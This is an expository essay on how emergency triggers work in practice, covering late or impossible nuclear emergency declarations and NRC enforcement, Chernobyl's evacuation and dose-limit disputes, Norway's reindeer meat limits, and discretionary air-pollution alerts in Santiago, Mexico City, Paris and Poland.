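The Perry plant in Ohio was late in applying the emergency scale twice in 15 months. On April 24, 2003, damage to used fuel set off a high-radiation alarm in the ventilation of the fuel handling building. The emergency scheme called for an Alert, but the shift manager did not follow it and the declaration came late, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees*. On July 20, 2004, workers took 2 hours and 40 minutes, instead of the allowed 15 minutes, to assess whether radiation readings met the criteria for a Site Area Emergency, Lochbaum reports. The NRC had cited Perry for the first delay six months earlier.

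Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania was also late in declaring an Alert, and the NRC cited it for the delay in November 2002. In August 2005, grass clogged the cooling water intake at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and the water level at the intake fell past the threshold for an Alert. The operators never declared one, so state and local agencies had no reason to mobilize.

Some failures came after the declaration. The Cooper plant in Nebraska declared an Alert but did not tell state and local governments within the required time, and the NRC also cited it in 2002 for being slow to call in its emergency staff. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, 49 sirens could not sound quickly enough. During an exercise at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, a logical error in a procedure led the plant to recommend sheltering after local authorities had already acted on the advice to evacuate.

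Some plants set emergency thresholds too high for their monitors to register. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, two action levels required radiation readings above the top of the monitors' scales. Lochbaum compares this to checking a 55 mph speed limit with a speedometer that stops at 40. The NRC took action against Kewaunee in October 2008. In April 2010, inspectors found the same fault in two action levels at Prairie Island in Minnesota, where it could have prevented the plant from declaring an Alert. In June 2011, they found it at Crystal River in Florida, in a General Emergency threshold that the plant had used for several years.

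In these cases the trigger could not have worked, however honest the operators were, because the monitor could not display the threshold value. The plants would have had other routes to the same emergency class, such as the barriers, but anyone relying on that monitor would have kept waiting. Three owners had the same problem within three years. That repetition is worse than the original error, because the NRC publishes its findings and checking a threshold against an instrument's scale isn't hard.

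Equipment failures can have the same effect. A radiation monitor at Prairie Island was out of order for almost ten months, from July 2011 to May 2012, which reduced the plant's ability to declare the two highest emergency classes for one of its reactors. The NRC found that staff had not recognized how much the emergency scheme depended on that monitor. At River Bend in Louisiana, workers knew the earthquake sensors were out of service for long periods in 2004 and 2005, but they did not bring in substitutes or give operators another way to judge an earthquake.

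A plant that wanted to avoid declaring emergencies could set its thresholds too high or let its monitors fail. Out-of-range thresholds fit that pattern, so some of these errors may have served that purpose. The error at Calvert Cliffs is evidence against this, because it could have led operators to declare too serious an emergency and recommend unnecessary protective measures. Staff had miscalculated the thresholds for the three highest classes when the plant replaced radiation monitors on one reactor, and the NRC issued a white finding in 2014. During a 2006 drill, a manager at Surry in Virginia also declared a Site Area Emergency when the plant's action levels did not call for one. In 2012, the NRC cited Columbia, in Washington State, for errors in the calculated releases for the two highest classes.

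Errors in both directions suggest carelessness more than gaming. This evidence is weak, because far fewer errors err toward caution than away from it. But an engineer trying to keep a reactor out of the news would be unlikely to choose a number that an inspector could disprove by looking at the dial.

The clearest dishonesty was in the paperwork. In 2001 the NRC cited Peach Bottom because two former maintenance technicians had willfully created false records of siren tests. In an August 2002 drill at Point Beach, the crew declared an Alert too late, and the plant's own review missed the error. The NRC issued a white finding for the review's failure and proposed a $60,000 penalty because the plant had given it inaccurate information about the review. The published summary does not say the inaccuracy was deliberate.

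### How often crews get it right

For 15 power plants whose names begin with C or P, the NRC's published lists of violations go back to 1996 and include three findings for mishandling the classification of a real event, one at Peach Bottom and two at Perry. That is a small number for more than two decades, but the lists leave out minor findings, and inspectors can't cite a plant for an emergency they never learned about. The lists also can't show how often crews declare emergencies on time, because they record only violations.

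Judging by drill results, late or wrong emergency declarations are exceptions. Under the NRC's drill and exercise performance indicator, each classification, notification and recommendation to protect the public counts as a success only if it is both accurate and on time. A plant needs a success rate of at least 90% over two years to keep a green rating, and nearly all plants achieve this.

The indicator counts each step separately, but people near the plant need all three to go right. If a crew had a 95% chance of getting each step right, and the chances were independent, it would get all three right about 86% of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 73%. In practice, a crew that does one step well will probably do the others well too, so the true figures should be somewhat higher.

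Drills are also easier than accidents because the crew knows an emergency is coming, nobody is frightened, and the company grades its own performance. The NRC has a sensible rule for this self-grading. Under its *Emergency Preparedness Significance Determination Process* (2015), a mistake in a drill does not count against a plant if the plant's own review identifies it, but missing the mistake or failing to correct it in time does. This gives reviewers a reason to judge their colleagues strictly. The rule also explains why Point Beach got its white finding for overlooking a late declaration in a drill, and not for the late declaration itself. Clinton in Illinois and Cooper both got white findings in 2001 for finding problems in drills and not fixing them.

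In real emergencies, the NRC generally issues no finding for a late classification if operators were busy with work needed to protect the public and officials still had time to act. This exception weakens the 15-minute limit a little, but in the first minutes the people who classify the emergency also have to keep the reactor cool, and it would be a mistake to punish them for doing that first. The exception doesn't cover delays that the company could have foreseen and prevented.

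### Changing the thresholds

A company that runs a nuclear plant can revise the plant's action levels, but it must first judge whether the change would make its emergency plan less effective. If it would, the NRC has to approve the change in advance. The NRC is then the second party that Schelling thought a binding promise needs, although the company initially decides whether to involve it.

Some companies have wrongly decided, whether by mistake or for convenience, that a change did not need NRC approval. In March 2004 the NRC proposed a $60,000 penalty against Point Beach for changing its action levels without approval in a way that weakened its emergency plan. In 2005 it cited Palo Verde in Arizona for making its emergency plan less effective without approval. According to Lochbaum, the NRC told the owner of the Summer plant in South Carolina in October 2007 that a similar change to its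 action levels would normally lead to a $130,000 fine, then waived the fine.

The sums are small. Point Beach's two reactors together produced about 1,000 megawatts, so at $40 a megawatt-hour, $60,000 was an hour and a half of sales. A finding also brings extra inspections, and its publication embarrasses the owner, which probably matters more. Most importantly, someone outside the company compared the new thresholds with the old ones, whereas Mississippi's smog plan went decades without a revision.

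The national template has been revised often and openly. The NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025) traces it from the agency's own guidance of 1979 and 1980, through an industry method the NRC endorsed in 1992, to successive editions of the Nuclear Energy Institute's template. The 2008 edition formalized planning for armed attacks. The 2012 edition added water levels in used-fuel pools, after Fukushima showed how much decision-makers needed that information. Most of these changes followed an event or a lesson from practice, and the NRC reviewed them in public.

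The largest revision made under pressure changed who had to take part in emergency planning. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that it could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to join in the planning, with the support of New York's governor. Since the 1980 rules depended on local plans, the refusal threatened to stop the plant from opening. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a plan written by the plant's owner alone, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency whatever they had said beforehand. Supporters argued that a county should not have a veto over a federal license. Critics replied that an evacuation plan could not be carried out without the police and the county government. Shoreham never went into commercial operation, because its owner agreed with the state in 1989 to close it.

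### Smaller zones and the overhaul begun in 2025

In late 2023 the NRC adopted an alternative set of emergency rules for small modular reactors and other new designs. Developers can propose a planning zone based on the calculated consequences of accidents instead of using the fixed ten miles. The zone must cover the area where people could receive more than 1 rem over four days, which is also the low end of the EPA's guide. For a small enough reactor, the zone could end at the plant's fence, and the surrounding counties would not need sirens or evacuation plans specifically for the plant.

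The case for this is that the size of the zone should depend on risk. A reactor with a twentieth of the fuel can release much less, and sirens, drills and planning staff are expensive for counties as well as companies. Evacuations also hurt people, which is the reason the Nuclear Energy Institute gives for trying to avoid overestimating a threat in its template. At Three Mile Island, the evacuation spread far beyond the intended area.

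Jeff Baran, then an NRC commissioner, opposed the change when the agency proposed it. The strongest objection is that the calculations describe reactors that almost no one has operated yet. Before 1979 the NRC also had reasons to think that a serious accident was very unlikely, and Kemeny's commission blamed that belief for the low priority of emergency planning. If a calculation is wrong, the county next to the plant will have no sirens. Supporters can answer that every county has some general emergency plan and that mobile phones now reach people faster than sirens did in 1980. Phone alerts help warn people, but they can't replace practice in evacuating a hospital.

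The wider overhaul began on May 23, 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The order set deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months, or November 2026, for final rules. It also required the agency to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

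A weaker assumption about the harm from low doses would not by itself change the emergency classes. The three dose thresholds depend on the EPA's guides, which the NRC cannot change, and the power-loss steps do not depend on dose. But if the EPA raised its guides in response, a template that kept its thresholds at 1%, 10% and 100% of them would become more lenient at every level, just as an air quality alert shifts when the government rescales the index. The barrier thresholds would stay the same, which is another advantage of relying on the condition of the plant.

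In September 2025 the NRC issued new guidance for existing reactors. It endorsed two industry documents, a seventh revision of the template for action levels and a method that lets some emergency staff respond remotely. It also described an acceptable way to justify having independent reviewers check the emergency program every 24 months instead of every 12. The guidance largely continued earlier work. The industry documents date from September 2024, eight months before the executive order, and the regulations already allowed the longer interval for companies that track their performance with suitable indicators.

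Under the new guidance, experts who can join from home may be available sooner, and they could still take part if a storm or an attack kept them from reaching the plant. But remote staff depend on communications, which the blackout at Vogtle disrupted. The longer interval between reviews saves work at plants that perform well, but a bad threshold could go up to two years without an independent check. At Crystal River, one had lasted several years under the old arrangements.

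The executive order is harder to judge, because its merits depend on how the NRC carries it out. Some of the present requirements are probably wasteful, and forty years of practice should allow the agency to simplify them. But the deadline is a concern, because earlier revisions generally took years and responded to a particular accident or a problem inspectors had found. This time the White House set the timetable first, and the commissioners had just seen that the president was willing to dismiss one of them.

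## Chernobyl and the moving dose limits, 1986 to 1991

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union already had a written trigger for protecting the public, with two dose levels. Ilyin and Pavlovskij's *Radiological consequences of the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union* gives them as 25 rad of external gamma radiation for level A and 75 rad for level B. For gamma rays, a rad, a rem and the older roentgen are nearly equal, so level A was about 250 mSv.

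Below level A, officials did not need to disrupt normal life. Between levels A and B, they were to decide what to do based on local conditions. At level B, they had to keep people indoors, hand out iodine tablets, restrict contaminated food and organize a rapid evacuation. But the timing of the evacuation depended on "the actual situation", so the response at level B was not fully automatic.

These levels were high. American guidance supports evacuation from a projected dose of 1 rem, a twenty-fifth of level A. The Soviet drafters chose a dose close to the level at which radiation directly affects the body, partly because they thought evacuation did harm. International bodies then recommended a range of 5 to 50 rad, which included level A but not level B. Leonid Ilyin had helped develop the criteria, so the article is partly a defense of his own work.

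### Thirty-six hours in Pripyat

Pripyat, a town of nearly 50,000 people, stood a few miles from the reactor. Nikolay Karpan, a nuclear specialist at the plant, writes in *First days of the Chernobyl accident* that the shift supervisor, Aleksandr Akimov, reported a "general radiological accident", the most serious class, at 3:40 a.m. Karpan also recalls that the director, Viktor Bryukhanov, said he had no right to order an evacuation. Later that day a deputy energy minister told the Communist Party's Central Committee that a Health Ministry directorate saw no need for one (Makukhin (1986), in *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*).

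A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy premier, started work in Pripyat at about 8 p.m. The historian Serhii Plokhy (2018) describes the argument that followed in *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*. Soon after 9 p.m., new explosions lit up the reactor and the wind carried more radioactivity into town. Armen Abagian, who ran a nuclear institute in Moscow, demanded an evacuation. Yevgenii Vorobev, the commission's senior medical officer, was reluctant because the projected dose was about 4.5 roentgens a day and the threshold was 75. Plokhy mentions only this upper level, but the published criteria allowed officials to consider evacuation from 25.

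The table uses Ilyin and Pavlovskij's dose rates to show how long a person who was always outdoors would have taken to reach each level if the rate had stayed constant. Indoors, the dose was two to five times lower.

| Time | Milliroentgens per hour | Time to reach 25 rad | Time to reach 75 rad |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 26, up to 9 p.m. | 14–140 | 7 to 74 days | 22 to 223 days |
| April 27, 7 a.m. | 180–600 | 2 to 6 days | 5 to 17 days |
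| April 27, during the evacuation | 360–1,000 | 1 to 3 days | 3 to 9 days |

Shcherbina agreed to evacuate shortly before midnight. Two party secretaries would not approve it, but Premier Nikolai Ryzhkov approved it for the next day. In a taped account reproduced with the *Official Pripyat Evacuation Announcement*, Valery Legasov, a chemist on the commission, said the physicists had insisted because they expected conditions to get worse. He said the medics "sort of supported this", so Vorobev may have resisted less than Plokhy suggests. The transcript puts the decision at 11 a.m., which must be a mistake for 11 p.m., since Shcherbina was not there in the morning.

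The evacuation ran from 2 p.m. to 5 p.m. on April 27. Most residents had probably received 1.5 to 5 rad, but blood tests on people who had spent long periods outdoors indicated an average of 13 rad. Officials honored the evacuation criterion in Pripyat and acted before it required them to, based on a forecast that residents' doses might exceed level A. A stricter reading of the rule would have let them wait for days.

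The evacuation rule worked poorly here. If the threshold had been 1 rem, a simple projection on the first day would have justified evacuating the worst streets, where a person outdoors would have reached that dose in about seven hours. Because the actual threshold was high, Vorobev had a respectable reason to wait.

Officials caused other delays themselves. Until the commission met, more than 18 hours after the explosion, nobody in the local hierarchy would take responsibility for saying that the reactor was destroyed. Any dose forecast therefore left out what the reactor would release next and was too low. Under the American scheme, an open, burning reactor would have been a General Emergency even without a dose forecast.

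Another 14 hours passed between the order and the evacuation. Lack of transport explains only part of the delay. Ukraine's transport ministry received its instructions at 8 p.m. and had 1,125 buses waiting near the town of Chernobyl by 4 a.m., according to *P.P. Volkov's Report to the Central Committee of Ukrainian Communist Party* (1986). Officials still had to list residents and plan routes. But a person outdoors on an ordinary street from 7 a.m. to 2 p.m. would have received 2 to 3 roentgens, about as much as many residents received in total.

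### The warnings nobody gave

The clearest breach was the failure to warn people. According to Karpan, the rules required officials to inform the public when radiation passed 0.05 milliroentgens an hour and to sound sirens at 200. A report that Bryukhanov signed on the first morning put the town's radiation at 14 to 54, at least 280 times the threshold for informing the public. One measuring point showed 360 by early evening. The town's radio did not announce the danger until about 1 p.m. the next day.

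Security officials also had the figures. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Untitled notice about the categories of the population* (1986), from the Ukrainian security service's files, lists similar readings next to the normal limit of 0.5 rem a year for people living near a plant. At the highest reading, a person outdoors would have reached that limit in ten hours.

Ilyin and Pavlovskij write that the authorities immediately told residents to limit their time outdoors, and that medical teams gave out iodine at all children's institutions. Plokhy also mentions tablets at schools but describes a wedding, soccer games and families eating ice cream outside. Karpan, who took his family out on the first afternoon after a police captain got them through a roadblock, says that nobody organized iodine distribution. Some children probably got tablets, but there was clearly no general warning.

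The evacuation criterion worked less well in the villages, which officials cleared over the following days. In Kopachi, Tolsty Les and some other places, people received 30 to 40 rad, above level A. The NRC's *Size of the Emergency Planning Zones* estimates that about 24,000 people received 35 to 55 rem. Ilyin and Pavlovskij say that the situation changed too quickly to keep everyone below level A, and that nobody reached the upper level.

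The controls on milk failed more badly. The prewritten criteria set level A for radioactive iodine in milk at 3,700 becquerels per liter (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the government adopted this as its limit after the accident. Milk in the worst areas reached 40,000 to 400,000 becquerels per liter. On May 17, three weeks after the explosion, 20% to 30% of the milk in two Belarusian provinces was still over the limit. Iodine collects in the thyroid, and thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer.

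### The fight over 350 mSv

People who stayed in contaminated areas were subject to a temporary annual dose limit of 100 mSv in the first year, five times the level at which Japan later ordered evacuations around Fukushima. The limit fell to 30 mSv in the second year and to 25 mSv a year for 1988 and 1989. These reductions tightened protection less than they appear to, because the short-lived isotopes that had supplied about three-quarters of the first year's external dose had mostly decayed.

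In late 1988 the Soviet radiation protection commission, which Ilyin chaired, proposed a single lifetime limit of 350 mSv, to apply from 1990. The limit averaged 5 mSv a year over 70 years and included the dose received since the accident. The government would move people from places where the forecast lifetime dose was above the limit. Elsewhere, life could go back to normal, without restrictions on local food.

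Foreign experts sent by the World Health Organization in 1989 said they would have chosen a limit two or three times higher. That September, 92 Soviet specialists wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in support of the proposal. *Concept of a lifetime dose of 350 mSv*, an article from Ilyin's own institute, acknowledges that critics in the affected republics called the limit "far too high and therefore inhumane".

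Science could not settle whether a limit of 350 mSv was acceptable. Under the risk estimates that international bodies adopted soon afterwards, a dose of 350 mSv raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by slightly less than two percentage points. Supporters could call this increase small, since about one person in five dies of cancer anyway, but opponents could answer that nobody had asked the villagers to accept it. Opponents also had good reason to doubt the dose forecasts, because families who ate forest mushrooms or drank milk from their own cow could receive far more than their village's average.

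The government had also lost credibility. On May 6, 1986, Shcherbina told reporters that radiation near the reactor was about 15 milliroentgens an hour. Karpan puts the actual level around the plant at 5 to 300 roentgens an hour, at least 300 times higher. Newspapers did not publish detailed contamination maps until early 1989, just as voters were choosing deputies in the first contested Soviet elections in decades. Candidates in Belarus and Ukraine had a strong incentive to attack a limit set in Moscow.

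The lifetime limit never took effect as planned. In 1991 Belarus, Ukraine and Russia passed laws based on two lower figures. Above 1 mSv a year, residents could generally claim benefits or help with moving away, and above 5 mSv a year the state was to resettle them.

The upper figure equals the old proposal of 350 mSv only if the dose stays at 5 mSv a year for 70 years. Cesium-137, the main isotope left, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so a person who stayed in a village at 5 mSv in 1991 would receive only about 170 mSv over the next 70 years, even if none of the cesium washed away.

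### Why the pressure pushed limits down

In Birmingham and Pittsburgh, the pressure on officials came from the steel companies that had to pay for a strict response. After Chernobyl, the strongest pressure came from people exposed to the radiation, and Moscow was expected to pay. A lower limit gave a family a claim to money, medical care or a new apartment, while under a higher one, the family was told to stay and stop worrying. Local politicians gained votes by asking for more. Political pressure can therefore tighten a limit after an accident as easily as loosen it, depending on who bears the cost and who has a vote.

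The Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, leaving the republics to pay the disaster's costs. Belarus spent about 22% of its national budget on Chernobyl that year.

Later assessments mostly found that the resettlement went too far. The International Chernobyl Project, which the Soviet government had requested, concluded in 1991 that the long-term measures generally exceeded what radiation protection required. In 2017 a British team led by Philip Thomas, an engineer, compared the cost of moving people with the life expectancy gained. By that test, relocation was worthwhile for 26% to 62% of the roughly 115,000 people moved in 1986, but not for the 220,000 or so moved from 1990 onward. People also lost homes, jobs and neighbors, and many older villagers found the move harder to bear than the radiation.

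These studies cover only the health effects of radiation, and a family that no longer trusted official measurements might reasonably have wanted to leave anyway. That is a good reason to pay people who choose to leave, but a weaker reason to force out those who want to stay. Late resettlement also could not reduce the thyroid doses, which came mostly from milk people drank in the first weeks after the accident.

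### Norway raises a limit

Rain had carried Chernobyl's cesium into the mountains of central and southern Norway, where reindeer graze. By July 1986, reindeer meat contained up to 90,000 becquerels per kilogram, while the legal limit for food was 600. The authorities condemned all the reindeer slaughtered in those regions that year, 545 tons according to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, and compensated the herders.

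By November it was clear that reindeer meat from the less contaminated north would also exceed the limit, and that 85% of national production would go to waste. The health authorities raised the limit for reindeer meat to 6,000 becquerels per kilogram. *The co-expertise experience in Norway after the Chornobyl accident* (Tomkiv, Oughton and Skuterud, 2026) gives two reasons. The average Norwegian ate only half a kilogram of reindeer a year, so even meat at the new limit would add about 0.04 mSv to their annual dose. Herding was also central to the culture of the Sami, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. According to a presentation by Liland, a Norwegian radiation scientist, keeping the old limit would have meant "a complete liquidation of reindeer herding".

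The timing looks suspicious, but Norway's authorities announced the change and its reasons openly. They also protected herding families, to whom the argument about average diets did not apply because they ate reindeer as a staple. The authorities advised these families to keep their cesium intake below 400,000 becquerels in the first year and 80,000 a year after that, doses of about 5 and 1 mSv. Only 13 kilograms of meat at the new limit would contain 80,000 becquerels. Families whose own animals exceeded the old limit of 600 received yearly payments to buy other food, and from 1987 they could have the cesium in their bodies measured.

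The state also paid herders to give their animals clean feed before slaughter, or to slaughter them in autumn, when contamination was a quarter to a third of winter levels. Herders began trying clean feeding before the government accepted it.

Some South Sami, whose herds were the worst affected, suspected that the government had raised the limit only to pay less compensation. They asked how meat could be dangerous at 601 becquerels one month and safe at 6,000 the next, when Sweden's limit was 300. Others thought the larger North Sami group had pushed for the change to protect its own sales. This second suspicion had some basis, because southern meat averaged 50,000 to 60,000 becquerels that winter and also failed the new limit.

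Norway lowered the limit to 3,000 in 1994, as contamination fell. Officials considered a further cut to 1,500 or 600 in 2008 but kept the limit at 3,000 after herders objected. One herder said a cut would be "comparable to a new Chornobyl". The herders said they would have to build fences and start clean feeding again, and that customers would wonder whether the meat had been unsafe all along.

Norway abolished its cesium limits for food on January 1, 2025, according to *Radioaktivitet i norsk mat* (Komperød, Østmo and colleagues, 2026). Few animals still exceeded the limits, and the health risk was low even without controls. A separate 2022 regulation contains emergency limits, matched to the European Union's, that take effect only if there is another nuclear accident. Herders can still claim compensation when their reindeer test above 3,000 becquerels per kilogram (Landbruksdirektoratet,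 *Forskrift om radioaktivitet i reinkjøtt*, 2025).

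## Alerts at officials' discretion in Santiago, Mexico City, Paris and Poland, 1990 to 2019

Norway had to raise its limit on reindeer meat openly because the old limit applied to every carcass. When a pollution alert takes effect only if officials declare it, they can avoid it less visibly by leaving the threshold unchanged and not declaring it.

Santiago, Chile, lies in a basin below the Andes, where warm air aloft often traps smoke and exhaust in winter. A 1990 decree created two levels of "episode", a pre-emergency when forecast PM10 exceeded 240 micrograms per cubic meter and an emergency when it exceeded 330. A 1997 clean-up plan added a milder level, the alert, at 195. On the official index, the three levels start at 200, 300 and 500, according to the government's information service, ChileAtiende.

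Under the 1999 rules, a weekday pre-emergency took 60% of cars without catalytic converters and 20% of other cars off the road. It also banned wood heating and closed the dirtiest plants, which together produced 30% of particle emissions from fixed sources. An emergency raised the shares of cars to 80% and 40%, and the closed plants' share of emissions to 50%.

### Santiago's evening decision

Forecasters use a statistical model that combines recent pollution trends with the next day's weather. If they expect pollution to exceed a threshold, they recommend declaring an episode, several officials sign off, and the government announces it by 8 p.m. Plants stop at midnight and the driving bans begin at 7:30 a.m.

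The intendente, the president's appointee in the region, used to declare episodes, according to the Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Informe GEC 2017* (2022). A presidential delegate now does so and has a lot of discretion, because under a resolution from the Ministerio del Interior the delegate declares an episode "cuando corresponda" (where appropriate).

At first, officials often used this discretion to avoid declaring episodes. The economists Mullins and Bharadwaj (2015) counted 148 days before the 1997 plan on which PM10 exceeded 240, and the government declared an episode on fewer than 60 of them. After the plan, it declared one on nearly all such days, although the threshold was the same and officials could still weigh "political considerations". Discretion alone therefore does not explain why officials declared so few episodes before the plan.

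Forecasting errors probably explain some of the missed days. Forecasting is still a weakness, since the PM10 model missed more than half of critical episodes between 2017 and 2022.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether officials failed to forecast an episode or refused to declare one. In June 2015 a Senate committee summoned the intendente, Claudio Orrego, to explain why he had not declared a pre-emergency on Friday, June 12. Senator Guido Girardi said in a press release carried by Mediabanco that PM2.5 had reached 300 micrograms, against a standard of 50, and called officials negligent. But the trigger that year was an index of PM10, according to *The Impacts of Air Quality Critical Episodes* (Dominguez, Hoffmann and Medina-Pulido, 2025). Chile introduced separate PM2.5 episodes after 2015, so Orrego may not have broken any rule.

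A declared episode that never occurs is just as hard to judge. Mediabanco reported that officials once declared a pre-emergency because readings were rising, then credited the restrictions when pollution stayed below the threshold. They may have been right, but pollution would also have stayed below the threshold if the alarm had been false.

### Did the episodes clean the air?

Air usually improves after a very bad day whatever the government does, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make any alert look more effective than it was. To avoid this, Mullins and Bharadwaj drew comparison days from the lax years before 1997. The government declared 91 pre-emergencies and emergencies from 1997 to 2008, and they kept the 35 with no other episode within five days on either side. They dropped one that had no close match and paired the remaining 34 with 100 earlier days that had followed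 similar pollution and weather. Then they compared how pollution and deaths changed in the two groups.

On the day of an episode, PM10 was about 22.5 micrograms (17%) lower than it would otherwise have been. The next day, it was about 37 micrograms lower. By three days after the episode, there had been about 15 fewer deaths among people over 64.

The result for deaths is much less certain. Its 95% range is about 1 to 29, and the 6% fall by the day after an episode was more than three times the fall expected from earlier research on PM10. The estimated drop in cancer deaths among the elderly was also larger than the drop in respiratory deaths, which is odd if cleaner air was the cause, though neither figure was statistically significant. The episodes probably cleaned the air and may have saved lives.

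Dominguez and colleagues found much less. They studied the winters of 2009 to 2015 and compared days that followed an index reading just above 200 with days that followed one just below. Episodes lowered the city's average PM10 by about 4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Daytime PM2.5 fell by about 9%, which was statistically significant. At the monitoring station in the best-educated district, PM2.5 fell by about a fifth over the whole day, but most stations in poorer districts showed no clear change.

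A reading above 200 raised the chance of an episode the next day by only 29 percentage points. Officials may still have followed the rule the rest of the time, because it depends on the forecast for the next day, not on the current day's reading. But the study relied on a weak signal, on fewer than 200 days.

The two studies also covered different levels of emergency. Mullins and Bharadwaj left out alerts, which made up 155 of the 172 episodes in the later study. Under the 1999 rules, an alert closed no factories and restricted only cars without catalytic converters. By 2015 this restriction affected few cars, because about 98% of the city's registered cars met the cleaner standard, according to an early draft of Rivera's *The Effectiveness of Temporary Driving Restrictions* (2017).

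In a later version, *Air Quality Warnings and Temporary Driving Bans*, Rivera (2019) found that car trips fell by 6% to 9% at peak hours during the bans, and that pollution fell at those hours too. The weak effect on daily averages is therefore due more to the limited restrictions in milder episodes than to drivers ignoring them.

### Mexico City and the missing indicator

Mexico City calls its environmental emergencies contingencies. El Universal's *Mexico City's air pollution levels exceed WHO standards by far* counted 20 of them between 2008 and 2019, all in 2016 or later. High ozone triggered 16 and PM10 triggered four.

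Mexico City's air was already polluted before 2016, but according to *Adaptation and mitigation of pollution* (Aguilar-Gomez, 2021), the city's alerts at that time only gave people information. The 2016 reform kept the trigger at 155 parts per billion of ozone but added driving restrictions.

Aguilar-Gomez compared alert days with a weighted mix of days that had followed a similar course but just missed the threshold. The information-only alerts did not improve air quality or health. After the reform, an alert cut traffic counts by up to 18% and respiratory emergency-room visits by 8%. Pollution rebounded on the second day, probably because people had postponed trips, but total exposure still fell. Drivers began cutting trips before the bans took effect, and Google searches about the program rose, which they had not done before 2016. People seem to have taken the warnings more seriously once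 the government backed them with bans.

In May 2019, smoke from hundreds of fires drifted into the valley. It consisted largely of PM2.5, for which the program had no trigger. The table gives the daily peaks of the PM2.5 index, taken from *Se activa contingencia extraordinaria PM2.5 y ozono* (2019) by the Comisión Ambiental de la Megalópolis, the regional commission that declares contingencies. For other pollutants, a contingency began at an index value of 151.

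| Date | Highest PM2.5 index | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | 109 | |
| May 11 | 138 | |
| May 12 | 146 | First health advice to the public |
| May 13 | 155, at 8 p.m. | Commission begins writing a PM2.5 procedure |
| May 14 | 161 | Commission declares an "extraordinary" contingency at 8 a.m. |

On May 13 the mayor told reporters that pollution was not yet high enough for more driving restrictions (Mexico News Daily, 2019). The index stood at 144 at 6 p.m., so the mayor was right by the ordinary trigger, but two hours later it passed 151. The commission acted the next morning under a clause for extraordinary contingencies, after a reading of 158 at 5 a.m. That reading was an index value, though MercoPress (2019) reported it in micrograms per cubic meter. The concentration was probably a little over 100 micrograms per cubic meter, since El Universal puts the PM2.5 trigger at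 97.4.

If the ordinary trigger had covered PM2.5, the commission would have had to act about twelve hours earlier, a shorter delay than the public anger suggested. LatinAmerican Post's *Mexico City under environmental threat* (2019) reported wide criticism of the government for not acting sooner, but the index was below 151 for most of the smoky days. The critics were therefore objecting to how high the threshold was, as well as to the lack of PM2.5 coverage.

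The gap harmed the response itself more than its timing. Barrios (2020), in a presentation on the episode, confirms that the program had no procedure for PM2.5, so the commission went into permanent session to write one while people were breathing the smoke. The city had been measuring PM2.5 for more than a decade, and El Universal found readings above the World Health Organization's daily limit on 66% of days. Unlike the operators at Kewaunee, whose monitors could not display the threshold, Mexican officials could see PM2.5 rise hour by hour, but they had no rule for how to respond.

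A missing indicator can therefore keep a regime from working even when officials otherwise honor it. This can happen without anyone hiding a reading or resisting a declaration, and the record shows no missed trigger because none existed. Here the clause for extraordinary contingencies, which relied on officials' judgment, filled part of the gap.

### Paris asks, the state decides

In Paris the dispute was about who could impose alternate-day driving, which bans cars with odd-numbered plates one day and even-numbered plates the next. The city could request it, but only the national government and its prefects could impose it.

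They did so on March 17, 2014, in Paris and 22 neighboring communes. The government later told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that most drivers had complied and that nitrogen dioxide and fine particles near traffic had fallen substantially.

Particles built up again in March 2015. In a press release on Wednesday, March 18, Ville de Paris' *Pic de pollution : Paris prolonge ses mesures de gratuité* (2015), the city acknowledged that the rules did not yet let it request the ban. Forecasters expected Thursday's pollution to pass only the lower "information" threshold. They expected the same for Friday, but on Thursday Mayor Anne Hidalgo asked for the ban anyway. In Ville de Paris' *Pollution : Anne Hidalgo demande à l'Etat de mettre en place* (2015), she cited the unusual length of the episode. Ségolène Royal, the ecology minister, refused. On Friday, Hidalgo asked again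 for a ban on Saturday.

The ban came on Monday, March 23, four days after the first request and the day after the first round of local elections. Le Figaro's *Pollution* (2015) had noted how close the refusal was to the vote. The timing looks bad, but Royal had a defense, because the forecasts were below the level that normally justified the strictest measures. The mayor and the government were both Socialist, so the dispute was not simply partisan.

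Euronews (2015) reported that on the Monday the city had about 40% fewer cars than usual at 9 a.m. and that police fined thousands of drivers 22 euros each. Royal lifted the ban after one day, as the air improved and forecasters expected rain. According to the Ville de Paris, Hidalgo complained again about slow decisions before the Paris marathon a few weeks later and asked the state to divert trucks around the region.

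A national order in April 2016 let prefects act sooner. They could now treat an episode as persistent and use the stronger measures if forecasters expected pollution to stay above the information threshold for two days running. The order removed Royal's best argument for waiting, but the state still made the final decision.

### Poland halves its alarm level

In Poland the problem was how high the alarm level was set. Under rules from 2012, the authorities informed the public when the daily average of PM10 passed 200 micrograms per cubic metre and declared an alarm at 300. The daily health limit was 50. Both thresholds were the highest in the European Union, according to Radio Kraków's *Minister środowiska podpisał rozporządzenie ws. ostrzejszych przepisów dot. alarmowania o smogu*. *Żelazne płuca Polaków* (2020), by the campaign group Krakowski Alarm Smogowy, shows that France declared an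 alarm at 80 and that Hungary did so at 100 on two days in a row. It puts the Czech level at 100, though Radio Kraków's *Poziomy alarmowania i informowania o smogu w Polsce zostaną obniżone* gives it as 150.

Such differences were legal because EU law did not require an alarm level for PM10, as Poland's environment ministry noted (Ministerstwo Środowiska, 2019). A Polish official could follow the national rule without warning the public on a day when PM10 was more than twice the French alarm level.

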